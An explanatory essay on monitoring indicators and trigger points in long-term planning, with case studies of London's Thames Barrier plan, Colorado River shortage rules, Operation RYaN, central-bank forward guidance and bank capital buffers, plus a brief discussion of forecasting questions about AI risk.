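An indicator also needs someone to collect the data and someone to act on them. *Designing monitoring arrangements for collaborative learning about adaptation pathways* (Hermans, Haasnoot and colleagues, 2017) examines this in the IJsselmeer region, drawing on workshops and on detailed interviews with six people from national and regional water authorities, the Delta Programme, a nature organisation and a farmers' organisation.

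The interviewees could easily list assumptions that might fail, but they found it much harder to name a value at which somebody should act. A regional authority said there would be a problem if the lake "frequently" supplied too little water, but this does not specify how often is too often or how much water the region is entitled to. The nature organisation said that no species should decline, but that by the time anyone noticed a decline it would already be too late.

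Hermans and colleagues attributed these difficulties to two causes. Some trigger points are technical, such as the amount of climate change at which a pump stops being effective, and setting them requires experts and models. Others are political, such as how many dry summers farmers should have to accept. Officials may avoid giving a number for these because a vague target gives them more flexibility. The only precise political values in the study were those the government had already agreed, such as a reserve of 20 centimetres of water in the lake, and those interest groups used to argue their case.

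Vagueness may be necessary to reach an agreement, as Lindblom might have pointed out. But it postpones the argument until the indicator has moved, when some parties will already know they are going to lose.

Monitoring costs are another source of tension. Local authorities and water users would have to provide much of the data, while national officials would make the main decisions. Hermans and colleagues therefore advised arranging the work so that those who supply data get something useful in return. They noted that frequent changes to the required data can make people tired and cynical. But if the requirements never change, reporting may become a routine from which nobody learns.

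### Forecasting questions as indicators

Planners have no equivalent of a tide gauge for a subject like the rise of a great power. Peter Scoblic and the psychologist Philip Tetlock proposed using forecasts instead, combined with scenario planning, as Scoblic explained in *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020). Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) summarises their reasoning that scenarios are often too broad to be useful, while forecasts of single events are too narrow.

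Their solution was to link each scenario to a cluster of short-term questions. The questions must be so precise that a clairvoyant could answer them without asking what they mean. Skilled forecasters then estimate the probability of each event and revise their estimates as news arrives. If the forecasts in a cluster all begin to move towards one scenario, policymakers are warned before any of the events happens. Fixing the questions in advance also makes it harder for people to find evidence for whichever story they already believe.

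A yes-or-no question is useful as an indicator only if both answers are reasonably possible and the answer would change people's minds. Scoblic and Tetlock considered four scenarios for China in 2050, ranging from triumph to collapse. They suggested that signs of triumph might include China controlling Itu Aba, an island held by Taiwan, at the end of 2020, or China's economy growing by more than 10 percent in 2023. Neither happened, but we learn little about 2050 from that, because few people expected either event even if China was on its way to becoming dominant.

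The Forecasting Research Institute tried to measure this usefulness in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024). The researchers began with a distant question, whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and defined extinction as a fall in the world population to below 5,000. They asked 21 experts and three forecasters with excellent records which earlier events would most change their estimates, then used the answers to write 75 precise questions.

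Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their view of the final question would change if it did or did not happen. The researchers used these estimates to calculate each question's value of information, which is how much learning the answer should change a person's belief on average. An event that would completely change someone's mind still scores low if it is almost certain not to happen.

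For comparison, the team took ten of the most popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions with an answer due by 2030, the interview questions were on average about nine times as informative, a statistically significant difference. Among those due between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

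These results show that asking experts what would change their minds probably produces better questions than choosing popular ones. The comparison was a fairly easy test, however, because people often answer popular questions out of interest in the topic, not as clues to something else. Learning the answer to the best question, whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 without an effective response, would remove only about 6 percent of the forecasters' uncertainty on average. Such an event is also a poor early warning, because by the time it convinces people, the harm they wanted to prevent has already happened.

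The estimates were rough, since only eight forecasters made them and spent no more than a minute on each. The forecasters tended to value questions about actual harm, while the experts, most of whom were more worried about AI, gave more weight to what AI systems could do and whether their behaviour matched human intentions. The two groups might therefore need different indicators to convince them. Nobody can yet check whether people will change their minds as much as they predicted, because the first questions will not be settled until 2030. The public can forecast four of the most informative questions in *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series on the forecasting website Metaculus.

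### Operation RYaN

In 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, the Soviet security service, told his officers that the United States and its NATO allies were preparing for nuclear war. He launched Operation RYaN, named from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", to look for signs of a coming surprise strike. The Wilson Center's *Crying Wolf?* calls it the largest peacetime intelligence operation in Soviet history. The KGB received money for 300 new positions to watch for a strike that the West had never contemplated, according to Unredacted (2014), the blog of an American archive of declassified documents.

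Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War* describes a 1984 KGB catalogue of 292 indicators, some as detailed as activity in the White House parking lot. The catalogue covered politics, the military, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy. The problem with its design was that the compilers began with an attack and listed what NATO might do beforehand. This is visible in the catalogue's translated title, *Indicators to recognize adversarial preparations for a surprise nuclear missile attack* (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1984).

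They also needed to know how often NATO would do the same things for other reasons. A full parking lot at night might mean preparations for war, but it might also mean a budget dispute, a crisis elsewhere, or even that American officials were worried about a Soviet attack. An event that is about equally likely whether or not an attack is coming provides almost no evidence of one.

The length of the list made false alarms more likely. If each of 292 indicators has a 1 percent chance of appearing on an ordinary day, and they are independent, at least one will appear on about 95 percent of ordinary days. Even a single indicator as good as the town's would not have been enough, because if the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000, an alarm raises it to less than 1 percent.

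The reporting system also encouraged alarm. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that he and his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming. But Moscow had ordered them to report alarming signs, so they did, and Moscow took the reports as confirmation. Documents described by History News Network support his account of the KGB's search for signs of an attack and show that fear of war reached the highest levels of the Soviet leadership in 1983.

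Historians disagree about how close this came to causing a war. In November 1983, NATO commanders practised the steps towards using nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83, which some historians consider one of the most dangerous moments of the Cold War. Colom Piella (2024), in *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?*, argues that there was no nuclear crisis, because RYaN was not yet operational and could hardly have reported an attack. Most of the newly available East German and KGB files on RYaN date from 1984 or later and don't discuss the exercise. The evidence that the warning system was badly designed is therefore stronger than the evidence that it nearly started a war.

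A better list would have been shorter and included signs that no attack was coming, such as NATO missile crews going on leave as usual. Analysts would also have needed the freedom to report that nothing was happening without damaging their careers.

### When people manipulate the measure

People can distort their reports, as KGB officers did to satisfy their superiors, but they can also change their behaviour to avoid reaching a trigger point. Hermans and colleagues describe a water company that required central approval for equipment replacements above a certain cost. To avoid the paperwork and delay, engineers ordered the parts separately so that each order stayed below the limit. This made repairs easier and the water supply more reliable, but the parts cost more in small orders.

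In this case, the engineers cared more about reliability, and the managers who set the limit cared more about cost. Nobody falsified a figure, but the order size stopped being a good measure of spending once approval depended on it. The economist Charles Goodhart described the same problem in monetary policy in 1975. It can also affect AI benchmarks when developers prepare their systems for the tests.

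The risk is greatest when the people who control a measure also gain or lose from the decision. A water authority can't change the global sea level, but it may be able to redefine a "shortage" if ten shortages in a decade would force it to pay for a new reservoir. Farmers who want the reservoir have the opposite incentive. Planners can reduce the problem by agreeing on definitions early, having someone with no stake in the result do the measuring, and comparing several indicators. They can also check for an unusual number of results just below the trigger point, a test that would have exposed the engineers' orders.

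### Dangers that give no warning

Some dangers develop too suddenly for any indicator to help. Haasnoot and her colleagues noted that abrupt changes are less likely to produce a signal in advance. They concluded that waiting for a signal can be too risky when an action has a long lead time and being late would cause great harm. Planners then have to decide before a signal appears, and pay for protection they may never need.

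A city cannot wait for a trigger point before strengthening its buildings against earthquakes. Scientists can estimate which regions are likely to have strong earthquakes over several decades, but they can't predict the day. The city therefore needs a building code that applies all the time, even though most buildings will never go through a severe earthquake.

Whether a warning comes early enough depends on the lever. Instruments near an earthquake's source can sometimes detect it seconds before the strong shaking reaches a distant city. A railway can start braking its trains in that time, but it cannot strengthen its bridges.

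## What has London's flood plan shown?

The sea rises slowly enough that people can measure it for decades before it overwhelms a city's defences, so London has had a better chance than most places to plan with indicators and trigger points. Its Thames Estuary 2100 Plan, which the British government approved in 2012, covers flood defence from west London to the North Sea until the end of the century. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, leads the work. It reviewed the evidence in 2016 and 2021, revised the main deadlines in 2023 and published the summary of a third monitoring review in August 2026.

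### The plan of 2012

A North Sea flood in 1953 killed more than 2,500 people in four countries, according to the IET, a British engineering institution. The disaster led the government to build the Thames Barrier at Woolwich, in east London. Its steel gates normally leave the river open to ships. When forecasters expect a dangerous tide, operators raise the gates to keep the sea out of the city.

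Downstream of the Thames Barrier, towards the sea, walls and embankments have to withstand the highest storm tides. Upstream, they only have to hold back ordinary high tides, because operators close the Barrier against anything higher. As the sea rises, more tides will be too high for the upstream walls, so operators will have to close the Barrier more often.

The planners' central estimate was that the sea would rise by 90 centimetres by 2100, but they wanted a plan that could be adapted to a rise of as much as 2.7 metres. They set the heights that the defences would need at each stage and treated the dates as provisional, so if the sea rose faster, the Agency would keep the heights and do the work earlier. Haasnoot's sell-by dates follow the same principle.

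The most expensive decision was what to do about the Barrier. Its designers meant it to protect London against a very high flood level until 2030, after which protection would decline but remain acceptable, according to PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?* The Agency later concluded that the Barrier could serve until 2070. For the years after 2070, the planners favoured either upgrading it or building a new barrier downstream at Long Reach. Other options included a barrier even further downstream, near Tilbury, and places to store floodwater. The planners postponed the choice until 2050.

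Some work could not wait, so in 2015 the Agency started a programme to maintain the existing defences. The Institution of Civil Engineers' project page, *Thames Estuary Asset Management 2100 Programme (TEAM2100)*, gives its cost as £450 million. Maintenance was a low-regret action because London needs sound walls however fast the sea rises. The planners also asked councils to safeguard riverside land to leave room for higher walls or a new barrier later.

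The Agency also helped create coastal habitat in Essex and Kent to replace 58 hectares that it expected the estuary to lose by 2025, as rising water narrowed the shore in front of the flood walls. Without it, wildlife law could have delayed later work on the defences, much as it could delay raising the water level of the IJsselmeer.

### Fifty closures a year

*Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the Environment Agency's review of the plan's first ten years, lists the ten indicators the Agency monitors: sea level, extreme water levels, river flows, the condition of the defences, the operation of the Barrier, people and property, erosion, habitat, the social and commercial value of the riverside, and attitudes to flood risk. The Agency checks them every five years and revises the whole plan every ten.

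The plan's clearest trigger point is an average of 50 Thames Barrier closures a year. Each closure adds wear and delays ships, and frequent closures leave engineers less time for maintenance. Beyond about 50 a year, the Environment Agency fears that the gates might not close when needed.

Each extra centimetre of sea-level rise should cause more gate closures than the one before, because fairly high tides are much more common than extreme ones. About 700 high tides reach London every year, and most are well below the level at which operators close the gates.

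The Agency has three levers for reducing closures without a new barrier:

- *Better forecasts.* Operators allow for errors in the forecast, so they sometimes close the gates against a tide that the walls would have held. The plan assumes that by 2040 every high-tide forecast will be accurate to within 20 centimetres.
- *No closures for river floods.* After heavy rain, operators can shut out the tide to leave room for water coming down the river from west London. The Agency intends to phase this out by 2035.
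- *Higher walls upstream.* London could then let in higher tides without flooding.

The winter of 2013–14 showed why the limit has to be an average. Operators closed the Barrier 50 times in that closure year, and Carbon Brief, a climate news site, reported that the government was reconsidering its long-term flood plans. A trigger point of 50 closures in any single year would have called for major work at once. But only two other years up to 2020 had more than ten closures, one with 24 and the other with 20. In 2021 the Agency still found no statistically significant increase in closures.

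That result is only weakly reassuring, because closures vary so much from year to year that the test could easily miss a real increase. The IET counted 221 closures in the Barrier's first forty years. That is about five and a half a year, roughly double the two or three that people expected when it was built but far below the limit.

### What the reviews found

In its 2016 five-year review, the Agency confirmed that the sea was rising and left the main deadlines unchanged. By 2021 it had new evidence on almost every indicator, but much of it was hard to interpret.

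Sea level at Southend, near the mouth of the Thames estuary, rose by about 1.4 millimetres a year on average between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 millimetres a year from 1990 onwards. The recent rate was similar to the projection in the 2012 plan.

The biggest change was to the forecast. British climate scientists had published new projections in 2018, and the Agency adopted the highest of them, a rise of 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100, partly because national guidance called for extra caution where a flood would be extremely damaging. The choice therefore also involved a judgement about how much risk London should accept.

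Sea level is an excellent indicator over a century, but in the plan's first decade the tide gauge could not show whether the higher projection was right. The sea rose by 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018, or about 10 centimetres in total. To reach 1.15 metres by 2100, it would have to rise by almost 13 millimetres a year on average after 2018, about three and a half times as fast. The Agency found the recent rate comparable to both the old projection and the new one.

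The Agency also revised its estimates of present water levels, which could move deadlines even if the sea itself had not changed. The average height of spring tides, the highest regular tides, was greater than the planners had assumed, which was a reason to raise the upstream walls earlier. The estimated height of an extreme storm tide fell, which was a reason to delay the downstream work.

The share of defences that met the Agency's standard for condition fell from 98.6 percent in 2016 to 97.5 percent in 2021, just below its target of 98 percent. The Agency thought that age and climate change were probably wearing the defences out faster than it had expected. Over thirty years, 93 percent of the river flows it analysed had increased, but flows varied so much naturally that it could not tell whether the increase would last.

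### The new deadlines of 2023

The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* sets out how it revised the plan:

| Decision or work | 2012 plan | 2023 update | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First raising of downstream defences | 2040 | 2040 | no change |
| First raising of upstream defences | 2065 | 2050 | higher sea-level projection and a new estimate of closures |
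| Choice of an option for the Barrier | 2050 | 2040 | more time for planning and approval |
| New or upgraded Barrier in use | 2070 | 2070 | no change |
| Options for the Barrier | two favoured | all open | costs and benefits now closer together |

The upstream deadline moved because the Agency had a better way of predicting closures. In *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*, Brand and Haigh describe a computer model they developed with colleagues in 2021 and 2022. It simulates many possible futures with different sea levels, storm surges, river flows and forecasting errors. It also includes natural cycles that make high tides higher in some years than in others. At the peak of a cycle, closures could exceed the limit earlier than the average sea level would suggest.

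Brand worked for the Agency and Haigh for the University of Southampton, so both had some reason to credit their own model. But they gave two specific reasons for the change, the updated climate data and the tidal peaks. The Agency moved the deadline based on a simulation, well before the number of actual closures could have shown the need.

The Barrier decision moved earlier because the Agency now allowed thirty years for planning, approval and construction, instead of the twenty in the 2012 plan. It still expected to need the new or upgraded Barrier in 2070. The Agency had also underestimated the work downstream, and raised its estimate of the planning time there from 5 years to between 10 and 15. To be finished by 2040, that planning has to begin between 2025 and 2030, or earlier if construction must also be finished by then.

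None of the ten indicators measures lead time. The Agency had been tracking the sea, the walls and the wildlife, but one of its largest errors was in estimating how long its own work would take. It could have expected long lead times from the history of the Thames Barrier. The government settled on the Woolwich site only in the late 1960s, after the 1953 flood, and work began in 1974, according to The Greenwich Wire (2026), a local news site. The Barrier was not in operation until 1982, 29 years after the flood.

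Reopening the options was a clear benefit of waiting. If the government had committed in 2012 to one of the two favourites because it looked like better value, most of that advantage would have disappeared within eleven years. But the narrower gap between the options also limits what London gained. When several options are about equally good, choosing the wrong one does little harm, so the right to choose later is worth less unless new information separates them again. The Agency plans to reassess all of them by 2030.

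One revision made the task easier by roughly halving the habitat loss the Agency has to plan for. In 2012 the planners expected the estuary to lose 1,200 hectares of intertidal habitat by 2105, but the Agency later corrected this to 598 hectares.

### A new barrier by 2050?

On 6 August 2026 the Environment Agency added the summary of its 15-year monitoring review to *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023), its collection of documents on the plan. Later that month, the Financial Times reported that senior Agency officials thought London might need to replace the Thames Barrier between 2050 and 2060, up to twenty years sooner than planned.

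Rosanes reports in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner* that the officials gave two related reasons. Operators were closing the gates more often than the Agency had anticipated, and the extra closures were wearing the structure out faster. The officials expected closures to reach 50 a year by 2035. A replacement would cost at least £20 billion and could take up to thirty years to build.

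The Greenwich Wire describes these dates as advice that officials gave to ministers, and Rosanes describes them as what officials told the newspaper. They are not a revision of the plan, and neither report connects them to the monitoring review. Caroline Douglass, the Agency's director for flood risk, confirmed only that it was "actively assessing options", including an upgrade or replacement. Neither report gives measurements showing how much of the problem comes from wear and how much from the rising sea. The officials may be right, but they also have a reason to stress the urgency because they need £20 billion from ministers.

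Ivan Haigh gave similar dates in *Before the flood*, a press feature reposted by the Greek website e-mc2.gr. He was "fairly confident" that the Barrier could last until 2050 or 2060 if the Agency stopped closing it for river floods, improved its forecasts and eventually raised the walls upstream. So even the earlier replacement date may depend on all three levers working.

At least two of them are in doubt. Ending the river closures could make floods worse in west London, and in 2026 officials on the Environment Agency's *West London Communities project* were still investigating how to protect the people affected. Rosanes reports that some in the Agency doubt whether the upstream work is feasible, because so many landowners would have to take part. If closures reach 50 a year by 2035, the Barrier will be at its limit fifteen years before the deadline for the higher walls.

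The dates are even harder to meet for the Barrier itself. If a replacement takes thirty years, the government needed to start by 2020 to finish by 2050, and needs to start by 2030 to finish by 2060. If it decides in 2040, the new barrier would be ready in 2070, which is just in time under the present plan but ten to twenty years late if the officials are right.

Preparing early could recover some of that time. Building the existing Barrier took about eight of the 29 years between the flood and its first use, and most of the rest was spent deciding what to build and where. The Agency could study sites, prepare designs and seek permission for more than one option before anyone chooses between them. Some of the money spent on this preparation would be wasted, but it would be a small part of £20 billion.

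### What flexibility gained and what waiting cost

A rigid plan could have led the government to build too late or too much. If it had scheduled its work for a 90-centimetre rise and never reviewed the schedule, it would have raised the upstream walls fifteen years after the date the Agency now considers necessary. If it had started in 2012 to build for a rise of 2.7 metres, it would have paid for enormous defences that London may not need this century.

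But governments seldom follow any plan for fifty years without revising it, so neither of these comparisons is fair. The new climate projections would have appeared in 2018 whatever kind of plan London had, and a competent flood agency would have read them. The 2012 plan had the more modest advantage of letting the Agency respond to a worse forecast by changing a date, without reopening the whole debate. The Agency could do this because it had already scheduled a review, had ten years of records to compare, and had worked out the heights and the main options in advance.

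Postponing a large project saves money if nothing goes wrong in the meantime. At an interest rate of 3 percent, delaying a £20 billion barrier by ten years is worth about £5 billion today. The saving disappears if the barrier's cost rises 3 percent a year faster than other prices. This is a real possibility, because earlier public estimates for a replacement were between £6 billion and £9 billion, although inflation and design changes may explain part of the increase. The £20 billion figure for the barrier alone is higher than the Agency's published estimate of £16.2 billion for all the estuary's flood defences until 2100.

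People have also continued to build behind the walls. Between 2009 and the 2021 review, homes in the area rose from 500,000 to 586,000, and the value of residential property from £200 billion to £321 billion. Most of this growth would probably have happened under any plan, and London needs the homes, but a flood would now do more damage and engineers may find less room for higher walls. The Agency has objected to ground-floor homes near the Barrier, and Greenwich Council now proposes taller buildings along that part of the river.

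Conditions in London favour this kind of planning. The danger grows over decades, a gauge near the mouth of the river has recorded water levels for more than a century, and hardly anyone disputes that central London should stay dry. With so much property at risk, an expensive defence can easily be worth its cost. One agency measures the danger, operates the Barrier and writes the plan. A government facing a danger that doubles every few weeks, or one that nobody has agreed how to measure, would lack most of these advantages.

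Even here, responsibility is divided. The Agency maintains only 12 percent of the estuary's fixed defences, or 39 percent by length, and other organisations and landowners maintain the rest. An 1879 law allows the Agency to repair neglected walls in London and charge the owners. It has no such power further east, though it maintains most of the defences there. ICE counts more than 3,000 riverside owners, and engineers at one of its meetings discussed whether the next stage would need new legislation. If it does, Parliament will have to pass the law early enough for the owners and the Agency to raise the upstream walls by 2050.

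## What happens when a trigger point is reached?

The Thames Barrier has never averaged 50 closures a year, so nobody has yet had to act on that trigger point. But water managers on the Colorado River, central bankers in London and Washington, and bank regulators in many countries have had to decide what to do when an indicator reached or approached a preset value.

### Tiers for Lake Mead

The Colorado River supplies about 40 million people in seven American states and part of Mexico. A 1922 compact divided the states into an Upper Basin (Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming) and a Lower Basin (Arizona, California and Nevada). Two large reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, hold water for dry years. Lake Mead is further downstream and supplies the Lower Basin.

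A severe drought began in 2000, and by September 2007 the Colorado River's reservoirs had fallen from 94 percent full to 54 percent. The Interior Department's *Colorado River Interim Guidelines for Lower Basin Shortages* (2007) explains that the government had no detailed rules for low reservoirs because it had never needed them. The interior secretary could cut deliveries to the Lower Basin but had never done so. Cities and farmers therefore could not tell at what lake level he would act, or how much water they would lose.

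The seven states agreed on a solution, and the secretary adopted it in December 2007. In a normal year, the Lower Basin states may use 7.5 million acre-feet of water. (An acre-foot covers an acre to a depth of one foot, and is about 1,230 cubic metres.) If officials projected that Lake Mead would be low on 1 January, the states would receive less that year:

| Projected level of Lake Mead | Arizona's cut (acre-feet) | Nevada's cut (acre-feet) | Total |
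|---|---|---|---|
| 1,075 to 1,050 feet | 320,000 | 13,000 | 333,000 |
| Below 1,050, down to 1,025 feet | 400,000 | 17,000 | 417,000 |
| Below 1,025 feet | 480,000 | 20,000 | 500,000 |

California lost nothing under these rules because it has a senior claim to the water, according to the Water Education Foundation (2020). Mexico later agreed to take cuts too, which brought the first-tier total to 383,000 acre-feet, as Western Resource Advocates notes. Below 1,000 feet, the rules set no larger cut. AquaPedia's *2007 Interim Guidelines for Colorado River Operations* explains that the secretary would instead consult the seven states about what to do next.

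The trigger point was reached on 16 August 2021. The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the dams, projected that Lake Mead would start 2022 at about 1,066 feet, and the government declared the first shortage in the river's history. Arizona lost 512,000 acre-feet, about 18 percent of its share, and farmers in the centre of the state bore much of the loss. A year later the lake fell into the second tier, and the cuts grew. Both times, the states accepted the cuts without reopening the agreement, and water users had more than four months to prepare.

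### Cuts that were too small

The agreed cuts took effect on time, but they were too small to bring water use into line with the river's supply. Even the largest, 500,000 acre-feet, was less than 7 percent of the Lower Basin's normal supply. According to the Interior Department's *Decision Framework for Colorado River Guidelines* (2026), evaporation and other losses at and below Lake Mead average about 1.3 million acre-feet a year. The 2007 rules did not charge these losses to any user, and the largest cut covers less than 40 percent of them.

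Governments and water users therefore kept adding agreements. In 2014 they started a programme of voluntary savings. A 2019 drought plan started the cuts at a higher lake level, 1,090 feet, made the later cuts larger and included California for the first time. This is why Arizona's loss in 2022 was well above the 320,000 acre-feet in the original table.

In June 2022 the head of the Bureau of Reclamation told the states to save another 2 to 4 million acre-feet within about two months, and warned that the government would act if they did not. The states missed the deadline, but the government did not impose cuts. A wet winter then eased the pressure. In 2023 the Lower Basin states offered to save 3 million acre-feet by the end of 2026, with about $1.2 billion in federal payments for most of it, and the government adopted this plan in 2024.

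Opinions of the 2007 rules became harsher as the lakes fell. The Water Education Foundation's *Milestone Colorado River Management Plan Mostly Worked Amid Epic Drought, Review Finds* describes a fairly favourable federal review that also stressed the need to listen to the tribes. Tribal representatives had largely been left out of the original talks, although ten of the tribes hold rights or claims to about 2.8 million acre-feet a year. By July 2026, the Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* found that the rules had given users the predictability they needed but had not reduced the risk enough.

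The two verdicts are compatible. The rules made cuts predictable and kept the states out of court for years, but the cuts were too small to refill the reservoirs. KANW's *Feds to impose new cuts on lower Colorado River states* (2026) reports that the two lakes together held 12.5 million acre-feet in August 2026, the least since 1957, before Lake Powell existed.

### Rules for after 2026

The 2007 rules were due to expire, so the Bureau of Reclamation began work on their successors and compared the candidates using methods for deep uncertainty. Its *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) calls the river's future flow "deeply uncertain". The Bureau warned that if analysts choose one set of odds and the future turns out wetter, the policy can be needlessly expensive or austere. A drier future would leave users short of water.

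The analysts tested each proposal against 400 possible sequences of river flow, according to *Using RiverWare and Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty Analyses*. As in Robust Decision Making, they asked in how many of these sequences each proposal met its goals and what kind of drought made it fail. The Bureau also published a web tool that let anyone design a set of rules.

The proposals differed in what they would watch as well as in how much they would cut. The largest cuts in this table include assumed reductions for Mexico:

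| Proposal | Indicator for cuts | Largest cut (million acre-feet a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic Coordination | level of Lake Mead | 1.48 |
| Supply Driven | level of Lake Mead | 2.1 |
| Enhanced Coordination | combined storage in Lakes Powell and Mead | 3.0 |
| Maximum Operational Flexibility | storage in seven reservoirs and recent river flow | 4.0 |

Combined storage is a better indicator than the level of one lake. Operators can raise Lake Mead by releasing more water from Lake Powell, without adding any water to the river system. Water users can also store conserved water in Lake Mead and withdraw it later, so less water may be available to everyone else than the lake's level suggests.

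The Colorado River states had a good analysis but still could not agree on cuts to water use, and they missed a federal deadline in February 2026. The Lower Basin states offered some cuts and wanted the Upper Basin to share them. The Upper Basin states replied that they already use less in dry years, because less snow melts into their rivers. The analysis showed that in the driest futures, even unprecedented cuts might not stabilise the reservoirs.

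On 21 August 2026 the interior secretary adopted a ten-year framework with wide limits. The government will normally write detailed rules under it every two years. Cuts to the Lower Basin states may reach 3 million acre-feet a year, or 40 percent of their normal supply. The Upper Basin has only voluntary targets.

For the first two years, the Interior Department's *Colorado River Guidelines for Coordinated Operations of Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) drops the tiers for Lake Mead. The Lower Basin loses 1.25 million acre-feet each year in 2027 and 2028, slightly more than under the most severe tier of the 2007 and 2019 rules combined. If the three states complete their agreement, Arizona will lose 760,000 acre-feet, California 440,000 and Nevada 50,000. The National Law Review's *Interior’s Post-2026 Colorado River Operating Framework Draws Immediate Legal Challenge* gives these losses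 as 27, 10 and 17 percent of the states' respective shares.

Some trigger points remain, and one at Lake Mead is automatic. Under the planned agreement, users cannot take back most kinds of saved water in a year that begins with the lake below 1,000 feet. But the trigger points that concern the size of the cuts lead only to talks between the secretary and the states, which are required if officials project that the lake will fall below 1,010 feet or rise to 1,125 feet. The rules for Lake Powell are firmer. Operators will reduce releases to keep the lake at 3,510 feet, because below 3,490 feet its dam can no longer generate electricity and water can leave only through outlets that engineers do not trust for long use. Below 3,500 feet, operators must also hold consultations.

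Nevada sued three days after the decision, and Arizona's water department asked to join the case in October. KJZZ's *Arizona water agencies are in court over the Colorado River* (2026) reports that they want the government to redo the plan, account for the harm from the cuts and spread them more evenly. The framework took effect on 1 October, and Arizona's cuts start on 1 January 2027, according to ABC15's *Arizona joins lawsuit over Colorado River water cuts*. In early November the court was still waiting for the government's reply, due by 10 December, according to Cowboy State Daily's *AG* (2026). A lawyer for Wyoming argued that only the Supreme Court could settle the dispute over the compact.

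Two-year rules let officials learn from each dry or wet year, but they require the states to bargain more often. Colorado's negotiator, Becky Mitchell, said constant negotiation would be "incredibly difficult" (Colorado Politics, *New federal plan sets short-term rules for Colorado River management*, 2026). In each round, states can hold out for better terms. Short-term events add to the pressure. By the end of October, operators had released about 458,000 acre-feet from the Flaming Gorge reservoir to support Lake Powell, and a marina owner there told Cowboy State Daily that this had all but destroyed his business. When heavy October rain ran into Lake Powell, he and others questioned whether the releases should continue.

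### The Bank of England and 7 percent unemployment

On 7 August 2013, the Bank of England announced that it did not intend to raise its main interest rate from 0.5 percent until unemployment, then 7.8 percent, had fallen to 7 percent. The economy was starting to recover, and the Bank wanted to reassure households and firms that it would not raise the cost of borrowing too soon. Central bankers call this kind of statement about future policy "forward guidance".

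The Bank listed three reasons for abandoning the promise early:

- It expected inflation to be at least half a percentage point above its 2 percent target 18 to 24 months later.
- The public no longer expected inflation to stay under control in the medium term.
- The Bank's financial stability committee judged that low rates were endangering the financial system and that no other measure could contain the danger.

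Carney also stressed that the Bank would not automatically raise rates at 7 percent. Reaching that number obliged it only to reconsider.

The Bank forecast that unemployment would fall to 7 percent in the second half of 2016. But the official figure for the three months to November, published in January 2014, was already 7.1 percent. The Bank replaced the guidance on 12 February, before the official figure had reached 7 percent. The figure for the three months to February, published in April, was 6.9 percent, so unemployment had fallen to 7 percent more than two years earlier than the Bank forecast.

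The Bank had expected workers to become more productive as the economy recovered, which would have let firms meet rising demand without hiring many people. Productivity stayed weak, so firms hired instead. Unemployment fell quickly, but pay grew slowly and inflation dropped to just below the target. The Bank had chosen unemployment as a sign of how much the economy could grow before prices rose too fast, but it proved unreliable for that purpose.

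Under the new guidance, the Bank would use up the economy's spare capacity, which it estimated at 1 to 1.5 percent of national income, before raising interest rates. It promised to raise rates gradually after that, and it published forecasts for a wider set of 18 economic measures. This probably gave a truer picture of the economy, but it was harder for outsiders to check. Anyone can look up the unemployment rate, but economists revise their estimates of spare capacity for years.

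The Bank cut rates once more in 2016 and did not raise them until November 2017, when unemployment was about 4.3 percent. A family that expected its mortgage to become more expensive when unemployment reached 7 percent would have been wrong by three and a half years. The Bank had never promised a rise at 7 percent, but because it had chosen a single memorable number, many people were likely to forget the conditions attached to it.

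The US Federal Reserve had made a similar promise in December 2012. It would keep interest rates near zero at least until unemployment fell to 6.5 percent, as long as its inflation forecast stayed at or below 2.5 percent and the public's long-term inflation expectations remained steady. Unemployment fell faster than expected there too. In December 2013, with unemployment at about 7 percent, the Fed said it would probably keep rates near zero until well after unemployment fell below 6.5 percent. It dropped the threshold in March 2014 and first raised rates in December 2015, when unemployment was 5 percent. The Fed's advance warning made the change less abrupt than the British one.

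### A buffer for banks

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators wanted banks to build up protection in good times that they could use in bad ones. In 2010 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards, introduced the countercyclical capital buffer. Capital is the money from shareholders and retained profits that absorbs a bank's losses. If regulators set the buffer at 1 percent, a bank with £100 billion of risk-adjusted loans needs an extra £1 billion of capital. In a crisis, regulators can cut the rate to zero, and the bank can use the £1 billion to cover losses or support new lending.

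The main indicator is the credit gap. Regulators take total borrowing by households and firms as a percentage of national income and subtract its long-term trend. The committee's guide sets the buffer at zero if the gap is 2 percentage points or less and at 2.5 percent if it is 10 or more. In between, the formula is:

buffer = 2.5 × (gap − 2) ÷ 8

For example, the guide gives a buffer of 1.25 percent for a gap of 6 points. Regulators may depart from the guide, and they can set the buffer above 2.5 percent. Banks normally get up to a year's notice of an increase, but a cut takes effect at once.

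The guide has serious faults. Rafael Repullo and Jesús Saurina, in *The Countercyclical Capital Buffer of Basel III* (2011), objected that the gap tends to rise when the economy shrinks. Suppose borrowing is 150 percent of national income and the trend is 148 percent. The gap is 2 percentage points, and the guide requires no buffer. If income then falls by 5 percent while borrowing stays the same, the ratio rises to about 158 percent. If the trend changes little, the gap is almost 10 points, and regulators following the guide would demand nearly the full buffer in the middle of a recession.

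The gap can also stay too low for years after a credit boom, because the boom has pushed up the trend. In Britain, the gap was deeply negative through the 2010s and the guide pointed to a buffer of zero. The Bank of England used its own judgement and had raised the buffer to 1 percent by late 2018. If it had followed the guide, it would have had no buffer to release when the pandemic arrived.

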